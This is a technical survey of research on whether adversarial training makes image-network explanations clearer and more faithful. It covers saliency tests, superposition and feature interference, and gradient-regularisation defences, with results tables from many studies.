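A sharp saliency map can barely depend on the model it is supposed to explain. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, or training it on random labels, and checking whether the map changed. As Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) recount in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, several popular methods failed these sanity checks, including guided backpropagation, which is known for crisp maps. The maps are crisp because guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so a map for a photo of a dog would show the dog's outline whatever the network had learned.

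Plain input gradients passed these checks. That rules out the worst failure, but a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong pixels. A more demanding test is remove-and-retrain:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Blank out a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, say 30 percent, in all training and test images.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
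4. Compare the result with what happens when the same number of random pixels are blank.

If the pixels with the largest gradients are the important ones, blanking them should lower accuracy more than blanking random pixels. The test retrains the network on blanked images because a network that has never seen half-blank images might fail on them for that reason alone.

Kim and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, along with the reverse version, which blanks the lowest-ranked pixels and should do little harm. In both tests, gradients scored better when the networks had been trained against stronger attacks. The one exception was the plain gradient of L2-trained networks in the reverse test. Multiplying the gradient by the input improved the scores further. That method failed the sanity checks, so a method can do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

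Shah and colleagues trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. With gradient rankings from ordinary deep networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the images kept less than about 40 percent of their pixels, so the gradient ranking was worse than a random one. With rankings from adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels gave better accuracy, and the difference grew with the perturbation budget used in training.

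Retraining tests show which pixels hold information that a new network can use, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the original network may have used something else. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both classes.

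Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99 percent of these images correctly, and blanking the square pattern hardly ever changed their answers. The ordinary networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the researchers always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. They concluded that an ordinary network's gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They proved that this can happen in a simplified version of the problem, but did not determine how adversarial training prevents it.

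This is the best evidence that robust training can make gradients more faithful as well as clearer, though the images are artificial. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found much less improvement on more ordinary images, using ROAD, a test that removes pixels without retraining the network. Adversarial training raised the plain gradient's score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, left it at 0.13 on ImageNette (ten easily recognised ImageNet classes), and lowered it from 0.22 to 0.21 on pictures of clothing. Scores for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette.

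The maps changed far more in appearance than one would expect from these scores. On CIFAR-10, the plain gradient's sparsity rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two kinds of test may have given different results because ROAD measures what the original network responds to, while remove-and-retrain measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels.

### Locating objects, changing inputs and reading skin lesions

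The benefit also depends on how the map is made. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on 12 image networks. One test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Another drew a box around the highlighted area and measured how well the two boxes overlapped. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better on both tests with gradient-based maps. They did not do significantly better with methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, or with methods that combine feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the network has already processed the image into larger patterns.

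Grad-CAM, a last-layer method, works about equally well on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so a developer who only wants to locate the object can keep the ordinary network and use Grad-CAM instead of the plain gradient. Averaged over ten networks, half of them adversarially trained, Grad-CAM passed the overlap test on 62 percent of images and the plain gradient on 47 percent. Grad-CAM took 34 milliseconds per image, compared with 26 for the plain gradient. Adversarial training would give a better gradient map, but with a large loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, a common network, had a clean accuracy of 56.3 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the ordinary version.

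Box tests don't settle whether a map is faithful, because they assume the network uses the object. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will fail. Nourelahi and colleagues also tried two popular tests of faithfulness that don't retrain the network. "Deletion" blanks the highest-scoring pixels first, and a lower average probability for the predicted class is better. "Insertion" adds the highest-scoring pixels first to a blank image, and a higher average probability is better. Robust networks scored better on deletion and ordinary networks scored better on insertion, mostly because robust networks are less confident. ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.56 with adversarial training and 0.89 without it, so its probabilities were lower in both tests, whatever the map looked like. Across networks, average confidence and deletion score correlated at 0.88.

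Counterfactual explanations avoid pixel rankings altogether. They show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, such as how much more an applicant would have to earn to get a loan. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), the search for a counterfactual favours inputs that the model itself considers typical of the new class. This is meant to keep the explanation faithful. Senthilkumar then measured how far each counterfactual was from real examples of that class, so a lower number means a more realistic one:

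| Counterfactual | Ordinary network | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, just across the boundary | 0.437 | 0.412 |
| Digits, well inside the new class | 0.390 | 0.221 |
| Housing data, just across the boundary | 1.673 | 1.196 |
| Housing data, well inside the new class | 2.358 | 2.762 |

On digits, adversarial training made the counterfactuals more realistic and reduced clean accuracy only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. On a table of California housing data, clean accuracy fell from 85.7 to 77.1 percent, and the counterfactuals well inside the new class became less realistic. The study used one small network design for each dataset, so it is weak evidence about tabular data in general. But it gives a reason to doubt that results from images apply to tables, where a small change in one column can alter what the whole row means.

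In medicine the evidence is still mostly visual. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions to distinguish melanoma from two harmless conditions. With adversarial training, the maps were sharper and mostly stayed within the lesion. In one melanoma, the map highlighted the areas where the colour varied, a common sign of the disease.

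The researchers judged the maps by eye, and they also showed failures in which a map highlighted hairs or dark regions of the image. Looking at such a map can't tell us whether it is faithful and the network did use the hairs, which would be a dangerous flaw in the model, or whether the map is misleading. A doctor would need to know which, and the same uncertainty applies to the maps that look right.

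### What clearer gradients cost in accuracy

Larger training budgets tend to improve gradients and reduce clean accuracy, so gradient quality should rise as accuracy falls. Kim and colleagues checked this by training CIFAR-10 networks with many budgets and plotting each network's clean accuracy against its scores in the remove-and-retrain tests. Gradient quality rose almost steadily as clean accuracy fell, again except for plain gradients from L2 training in the reverse test. For a given score, L2-trained networks lost less accuracy than L∞-trained networks when the test removed the most important pixels, but more when it removed the least important ones.

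This is the most direct measurement of the conflict between accuracy and explanation in robust networks, but it comes from one small network that reached only 73.6 percent clean accuracy even with ordinary training. It also shows only a correlation, because the budget affects both accuracy and explanation quality. A method that improved gradients another way might not reduce accuracy as much.

The conflict may still have a deeper cause. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that ordinary networks rely on real but fragile patterns that people can't see, a faithful map of an accurate network should look strange to a person. Adversarial training would then make the map clearer by producing a different network that no longer uses those patterns. A hospital that kept its more accurate network couldn't use the robust network's map to explain the accurate network's decisions.

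Giving up accuracy for robustness makes gradients clearer only up to a point. Srinivas and colleagues compared networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that computes how to change a picture to make it look more natural. The resemblance rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. Accuracy also fell in the most robust networks, so a developer who goes past that level loses both accuracy and clarity. Kim and colleagues found no such peak, perhaps because they stopped at smaller perturbation budgets or because their tests measure how informative the highlighted pixels are rather than how natural the gradient looks.

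At the other end of the range, very small budgets seem to offer clearer gradients almost for free. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with several L∞ budgets:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
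| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

In the example pictures, even the network trained with a budget of 1/255 had gradients that followed the object. It was as accurate as the ordinary network but had almost no robustness at 8/255, so a clear gradient is weak evidence that a model can withstand a serious attack. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that training with a one-step attack worked about as well as PGD on their other tasks. Using a one-step attack would avoid most of the extra computing.

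One of those tasks was to locate birds in photographs using a network trained only on species labels. The smallest of three budgets worked best. It raised the share of birds located correctly from 60.4 to 77.9 percent and lowered the accuracy of species recognition from 81.1 to 78.7 percent. The largest budget did worse than the smallest on both measures, at 69.9 and 70.0 percent respectively.

Lunk and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training with small perturbation budgets was about as accurate as ordinary training, but it made gradients sparser and the sums of their absolute values much smaller. This fits their theorem, in which a budget approaching zero determines which of several equally accurate classifiers training produces.

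These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because the studies measured different things. Aggarwal and colleagues relied on example pictures and on locating objects, and Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity, so neither study of small budgets tested whether the maps were faithful. Kim and colleagues did test faithfulness, and the scores kept improving as the budget grew. A small budget therefore probably gives much of the visible clarity but only part of the gain in faithfulness.

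Even a small budget can reduce accuracy substantially. When Bhusal and colleagues trained a network on ImageNette with a budget of only 1/255, clean accuracy dropped from 96.3 to 70.8 percent, and the plain gradient was no more faithful than before. Larger images give an L∞ attacker more pixels to change, but that can't fully explain the drop, since Lunk and colleagues saw little loss at small budgets on full ImageNet. The details of training probably matter too, so a developer would have to measure the loss of accuracy for each new model and dataset.

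To improve the maps further, Margeloiu and colleagues took an adversarially trained skin-lesion network and retrained its later layers on ordinary images at a low learning rate. The maps became sharper. This suggests that only the early layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, need to be robust for the gradient to look clear.

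## Overlapping features as a common cause of opacity and fragility

Input gradients don't show how a network stores what it has learned. Some researchers think the way networks store features makes individual neurons hard to interpret and also lets small changes to an input fool the whole network. If they are right, changing how a network stores features could make it both clearer and more robust, but it would probably lose some accuracy.

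### More features than dimensions

The activity of a layer with n neurons is a list of n numbers, or a point in a space with n dimensions. Researchers often treat a feature, such as "contains a dog's snout", as a direction in that space. The further the activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. If all the directions had to be at right angles, the layer could represent at most n features.

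Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

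The price is interference, meaning that one feature's activity shows up in the readings of others. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i (with length 1) and aᵢ is its strength, then

reading of feature j = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much two directions overlap, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they coincide. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon overlap by 0.31, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour look 31 percent active. If few features are active at once, the network can filter this out by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading and setting negative results to zero. Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

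Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret because there aren't enough of them for each feature to have its own. One neuron might respond to dog snouts, staircases and the colour red, so someone who sees it respond can't tell which of these caused it. Sparse autoencoders can help by finding the feature directions, but interference also affects the connections between features. The informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this a central issue for moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding the model more broadly.

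### How an attack adds up small overlaps

Suppose forty features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the network ignores any reading of the target below 0.15. On an ordinary input, perhaps two of the forty are fully active, with a strength of 1. They add 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the reading, so the network correctly treats the target as absent.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 gains only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 from any one of the forty. Changing all forty adds 0.2, which makes the network detect a feature that isn't there. Random noise would almost never do this. If each feature moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical total would be 0.005 × √40, or about 0.03.

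The arithmetic is the same as for the fifty small weights in the linear model, and the effect of the overlaps again depends on which norm limits the attacker. If the attacker can also push the target itself by 0.1, the overlaps triple the effect on the target's reading, from 0.1 to 0.3. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the overlaps raise the effect only from 0.1 to 0.105. An L2 attacker gains much more when the features are packed more tightly. If 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, the typical overlap is at least 0.2, and the overlaps multiply the attacker's effect by √5, or about 2.2.

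### Tests in toy models

Elhage and colleagues also tested their toy models with adversarial attacks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They predicted that robust models would perform worse because they would have to give up some superposition. They called the link to adversarial examples preliminary and thought it very unclear how far the toy models' behaviour would generalise to real networks.

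Three years later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested cause and effect in both directions. Its toy models compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. The attack added an L2 perturbation of up to 10 percent of the input's average length, chosen to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition across 30 models by changing how often features were present in the data. Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to attack. Vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis do not explain. Changing the data could also have affected vulnerability directly, but they argue that rarer features should by themselves make a model harder to attack, which would hide the effect of superposition rather than create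 it.

Gorton and Lewis then varied robustness by training some models on an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Robust models were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

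Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, predicted the attacks themselves. Their toy classifier receives evidence for k classes, squeezes it through m dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. They proved that the best L2 attack for moving an input from class s towards class t changes the evidence in proportion to

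Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that squeezes the input into m dimensions and w_s and w_t are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. A third class is therefore part of the attack to the extent that its direction overlaps with w_t − w_s. PGD, which knows nothing about this formula, found almost the same attacks. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0 for random changes.

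Robust accuracy also fell as the team put more classes into the same number of dimensions:

| Size of the toy model | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, so superposition may not explain the whole drop. But the toy models were more than 95 percent accurate on clean inputs, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

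Overlap can also explain why an attack made for one network often works on another. Among independently trained toy models, 98 percent of attacks transferred when the training data led to almost the same arrangement of features in each model, but only 5 percent did when the arrangement depended on chance.

### Tests in image networks

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. Each one represented a layer's activity using eight times as many features as the activity had values, allowed only 8, 16 or 32 of those features to be active at a time, and reconstructed the activity from them. The more features a layer packs in, the worse the reconstruction should be.

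They applied this to versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different L2 attack budgets. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network's activity may be less varied because the network ignores fine detail, which would make the activity easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped.

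They also counted active features during attacks. In the last of the network's four main stages, an average of 126 features were active on clean images and 351 under PGD. This is consistent with an attack that changes many features slightly, although a one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness followed, as the toy experiment did. Stevinson and colleagues came closer. They trained vision transformers (image networks built like language models) on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the last layer before the output, which forces the ten classes to overlap there. They checked whether an attack meant to move an image from one class to another also changed the scores of the other eight classes in the way expected from the overlaps.

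| Width of last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Correlation between predicted and actual side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

In the narrow networks, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay led the network to use only a few of its 384 dimensions. As the number of dimensions in use fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

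But removing most of the overlap did not make the networks robust. Robust accuracy stayed between 11 and 14 percent at every width. The attack overturned about 80 percent of the correct answers in the narrowest network and about 85 percent in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the flat robust accuracy that low capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. The result is also evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause, because the attack worked just as well with most of that overlap removed. The experiment didn't control superposition in earlier layers, however, and they may still have had plenty of it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input.

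### When adversarial training adds features

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training often increases superposition. If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training should always reduce it.

They measured superposition in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity.
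2. Add up how strongly each of its features is active over many inputs, and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share, pᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when the shares are equal.
4. Take F = eᴴ as the effective number of features, and divide by the number of neurons to get the degree of superposition.

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one feature has 70 percent of the activity and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. In a layer with two neurons, the degree of superposition would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. In toy models where the true degree of superposition was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

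The team used PGD to train small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with up to ten classes and attack budgets from 0 to 0.3. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features when there were two classes, in some cases doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60 percent when there were ten.

To compare many networks, the team fitted a line to the number of features at each budget and divided the line's slope by the number of features without adversarial training. A slope of 1 means that a budget of 0.3 adds 30 percent more features. The tasks had two, three, five or ten classes, and each step up in difficulty lowered the slope by 0.745 on average. At a budget of 0.3, each step therefore lowers the feature count by about 22 percent of the number without adversarial training. Larger networks had higher slopes. In networks with one hidden layer, the slope rose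 by 0.220 for each unit of the logarithm of the layer's size. Under adversarial training, the smallest networks lost features even on easy tasks, while the largest gained them even with ten classes.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the slope rose by 31.0 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the network's width. These slopes are on a much larger scale than those of the small networks, so only the direction can be compared. They also come from only four widths. At the standard width, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the last layers had up to four times as many as before.

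Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features to defend against attacks, while a network without it has to drop some. This may explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only reductions. Their toy models had five times as many features as dimensions, and sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes is hard for a ResNet-18.

The results contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, in which robustness always means fewer features. They are easier to reconcile with a version in which harmful overlaps cause fragility, because F doesn't measure how features are arranged. A wide network could add features but arrange them so that an attacker can't add up their overlaps, and Gorton and Lewis had already found signs that arrangement matters. But nobody has shown that this happens in the networks that gained features.

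Bereska and colleagues note that F also depends on the settings of the autoencoder, which may split one real feature into several, so F is useful for comparing networks but isn't a literal count. Some results don't fit the two regimes. In some networks, a moderate budget added features and a larger one removed them, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The experiments show only that adversarial training and superposition change together. To test causation, the researchers suggest building networks that limit superposition, for instance with SoLU, which makes neurons compete, and then attacking them.

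These findings also weaken superposition as an explanation for the clear gradients of robust networks. If gradients became clearer because networks stored fewer features, they shouldn't become clearer in networks that gained features. Bereska and colleagues didn't measure whether those networks became easier to interpret.

### Which features a robust network drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features disappear when adversarial training does reduce superposition. He used the same toy model as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust.

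At all four levels of sparsity he tried, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 weak features and kept the other 30. An ordinary model kept all 100 at the two highest levels, which shows that the model had room for the weak features, so the adversarially trained model must have dropped them because of the attack.

The design made this result likely. The attack budget was 10 percent of the inputs' average length, or roughly 1 or more, while a weak feature can never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore swamp any weak feature with a fraction of the budget. Elimadi also limited the test to inputs in which each feature was absent 78 to 90 percent of the time, because his earlier experiments had shown a consistent difference in that range. At 70 percent or below, both kinds of model dropped most features, and at 98 percent or above both kept everything. The result therefore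 doesn't show how common the effect is.

The toy model also doesn't show how much the dropped features would have contributed to accuracy. It only has to reconstruct its input, and losing a strong feature at full strength adds 900 times as much squared error as losing a weak one, so dropping the weak features added little error. In a classifier, many weak features together can contribute a lot to accuracy. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, 10,000 of them gave almost perfect clean accuracy. A network that dropped them would have less interference and be easier to read, but it would misclassify more ordinary images.

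Whether a developer can avoid this loss depends on why the features are fragile. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, the fragility comes from the data, so a larger network can't help. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that it can also come from how the network stores features. A feature that is fragile because its direction overlaps with those that decide the class might be robust if its direction were at right angles to them. A wider network would have room to separate the features and keep them, so the developer would use more computing power instead of losing accuracy. Bereska and colleagues found extra features in wide networks, which fits this idea, but they didn't test whether those were the useful features that a narrower network would have dropped.

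### Whether single-meaning features make a network more robust

A developer could also make features easier to read first and then check whether the network becomes more robust. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with "monosemantic" ones, each of which responds to a single kind of thing. To produce monosemantic features, they either forbade negative values during training, which leaves most features at zero for any given image, or trained a sparse autoencoder on a finished network and used the autoencoder's features instead of the network's own.

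They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features, using 100 ImageNet classes and deliberately giving some training images the wrong label:

| Features | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| No negative values | 66.7% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-100, single-meaning features lowered accuracy by up to 1.7 points when the labels were correct, but raised it by up to 9.2 points when 90 percent of labels were wrong. They also helped when test images had random noise added, and when a network was fine-tuned on only a tenth of the training images.

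A small calculation by Zhang and colleagues suggests why. They compared a feature that stores only x₁ with one that stores x₁ − x₂, which puts two features into one dimension. With correct labels, the mixed feature separates the two classes better because it contains more information. But wrong labels degrade it more, and once 25 percent of labels are wrong, the single-meaning feature separates the classes at least as well.

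Zhang and colleagues didn't run any attacks, so none of this shows that single-meaning features protect against them. Resistance to random noise is a poor guide to resistance to attacks, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker's changes add up. Their results do show that features can be made more readable with little loss of clean accuracy, at least in a ResNet-18.

### Language models

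Superposition is almost certainly common in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a list of 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Bereska and colleagues measured the effective features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found the most in its early layers, but they didn't train the model against attacks.

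Zhang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a robustness test. Fine-tuning a chat model on a new task can undo some of its safety training, so they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a method that keeps many of the internal updates at zero. They scored the model's answers for safety, with lower scores being safer. After training on film reviews, its average score was 3.5, compared with 4.8 before fine-tuning and 7.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. It also classified the reviews slightly better. After training on general instructions, the two methods gave almost the same safety score, 6.0 and 6.1. The experiment tested forgetting and didn't involve an attacker. The team measured how many values were zero but didn't check whether individual features had become easier to interpret.

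Nobody appears to have trained a language model against attacks and then measured whether its features overlap less. Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that interference matters in large language models too, since bigger models have more dimensions but also more concepts to store.

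## Using explanations to defend a model

If robust training makes gradients easier to read, training a network to have readable gradients might make it robust. Developers have tried this, and have also used explanations to decide which parts of an image a network should ignore and to spot inputs that someone has altered. An adaptive attack is the proper test of any such defence, but few of these defences have been tested that way.

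### Penalising large gradients

A network with a small input gradient should be hard to attack, because small changes to an image then have little effect on the loss. For very small changes, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times the gradient's length. With a length of 2 and a budget of 0.1, that is about 0.2. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks to minimise

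L(θ, x, y) + λ × Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)²

Here L is the ordinary loss, each xᵢ is a pixel and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced this penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise, and called it double backpropagation.

The name comes from the way the algorithm updates the network. It needs to know how the penalty changes with each parameter θ, but the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels. The algorithm therefore has to differentiate a second time:

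∂/∂θ of (∂L/∂xᵢ)² = 2 × ∂L/∂xᵢ × ∂²L/∂θ∂xᵢ

The penalty made each training step take slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training. One-step adversarial training took nearly three times as long as ordinary training, and the seven-step version takes roughly eight times as much computation. The penalised networks also seemed to need more training steps to reach high accuracy.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. They chose a λ that kept at least 97 percent of the network's clean accuracy, and the drop in accuracy was usually too small to be significant. Against images altered to fool a different network, the penalised networks did about as well as adversarially trained ones when the alterations were small and generally better when they were large. But they were much easier to fool when the attacker used their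 own gradients, and Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that such networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks".

The comparison also favored gradient penalties, because the adversarial training used only one-step attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) noted that gradient penalties had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training. One likely reason is that the penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the training image. The loss can be flat there and still rise steeply a few steps away, within reach of a multi-step attack.

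The penalty made the network's mistakes easier to understand. Ross and Doshi-Velez altered pictures of digits until a network misread them, then asked 11 people what they saw. For handwritten digits, people agreed with the penalised network's wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for the ordinary network. To fool the penalised network, an attacker apparently had to make the picture look more like another digit. The study was small and didn't include an adversarially trained network.

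### Copying the gradients of a robust network

A penalty on size treats all pixels alike. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, also trained the gradient to point in a chosen direction, by minimising

L − λ₁ × cos(g, m) + λ₂ × ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score and m is a target map for that image.

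The best target maps came from an adversarially trained network. For each training image, the team made 50 noisy copies and averaged the network's gradients over them, a method called SmoothGrad. They then set the values close to the average to zero, which left only the strongest parts of the map. For comparison, they also tried maps from an ordinary network and maps with the pixels randomly shuffled. They attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with 40-step PGD:

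| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Shuffled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training (L2) | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

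Shuffled maps gave almost as much robustness as the size penalty alone, even though they contain no useful picture, so most of that 29 percent comes from making the gradient smaller. Maps from a robust network added another 17 points at 4/255, while maps from an ordinary network added nothing.

Two explanations remain for the 17 points. Readable gradients may make a network robust, or the new network may have copied some of the older network's robustness. Noack and colleagues favour the first explanation, because smoothed maps worked better than the robust network's plain gradients, which gave 39.9 percent at 4/255. But smoothing also removes noise, and a cleaner map may be easier to copy whether or not a person can read it.

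Noack and colleagues' method is a poor choice for a developer. It requires adversarial training followed by a second training run with double differentiation. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was less accurate and less robust than the adversarially trained one. They say they don't intend the method as a practical defence.

### Human-looking gradients without a robust network

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) ruled out copying by training networks only on unaltered images and taking the target gradients from sources that had never involved adversarial training. For every image and class, the target is a direction that should make the image look more like that class.

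The simplest target points from the image towards the average picture of the class. A better one comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make a picture look more natural in general, and how to make it look more like a natural picture of class y. Subtracting one from the other leaves the change that is specific to the class:

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The training loss depends on the gradient's direction but not its size. In a two-dimensional example of why direction matters, Ganz and colleagues placed clusters of points along a straight line, with the two classes alternating. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran so close to the points that a small move off the line changed the predicted class. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 15, its accuracy was zero. When the researchers trained the gradients to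 point towards the nearest example of the other class, the boundary moved away from the points and accuracy under attack was 75.5 percent. Along the line, the halfway point between neighbouring clusters is about 22 units from either centre, which is more than the attack's budget.

On CIFAR-10 they tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with AutoAttack:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget of 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget of 8/255 |
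|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, class averages as targets | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, L2 adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, L∞ adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, diffusion targets | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
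| Transformer, L2 adversarial training | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| Transformer, L∞ adversarial training | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

These results are more convincing than those for the size penalty. If the network had only hidden its gradients, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack would probably have exposed this. The finished network also has no extra component for an adaptive attacker to work around, although Ganz and colleagues didn't design an attack specifically for it.

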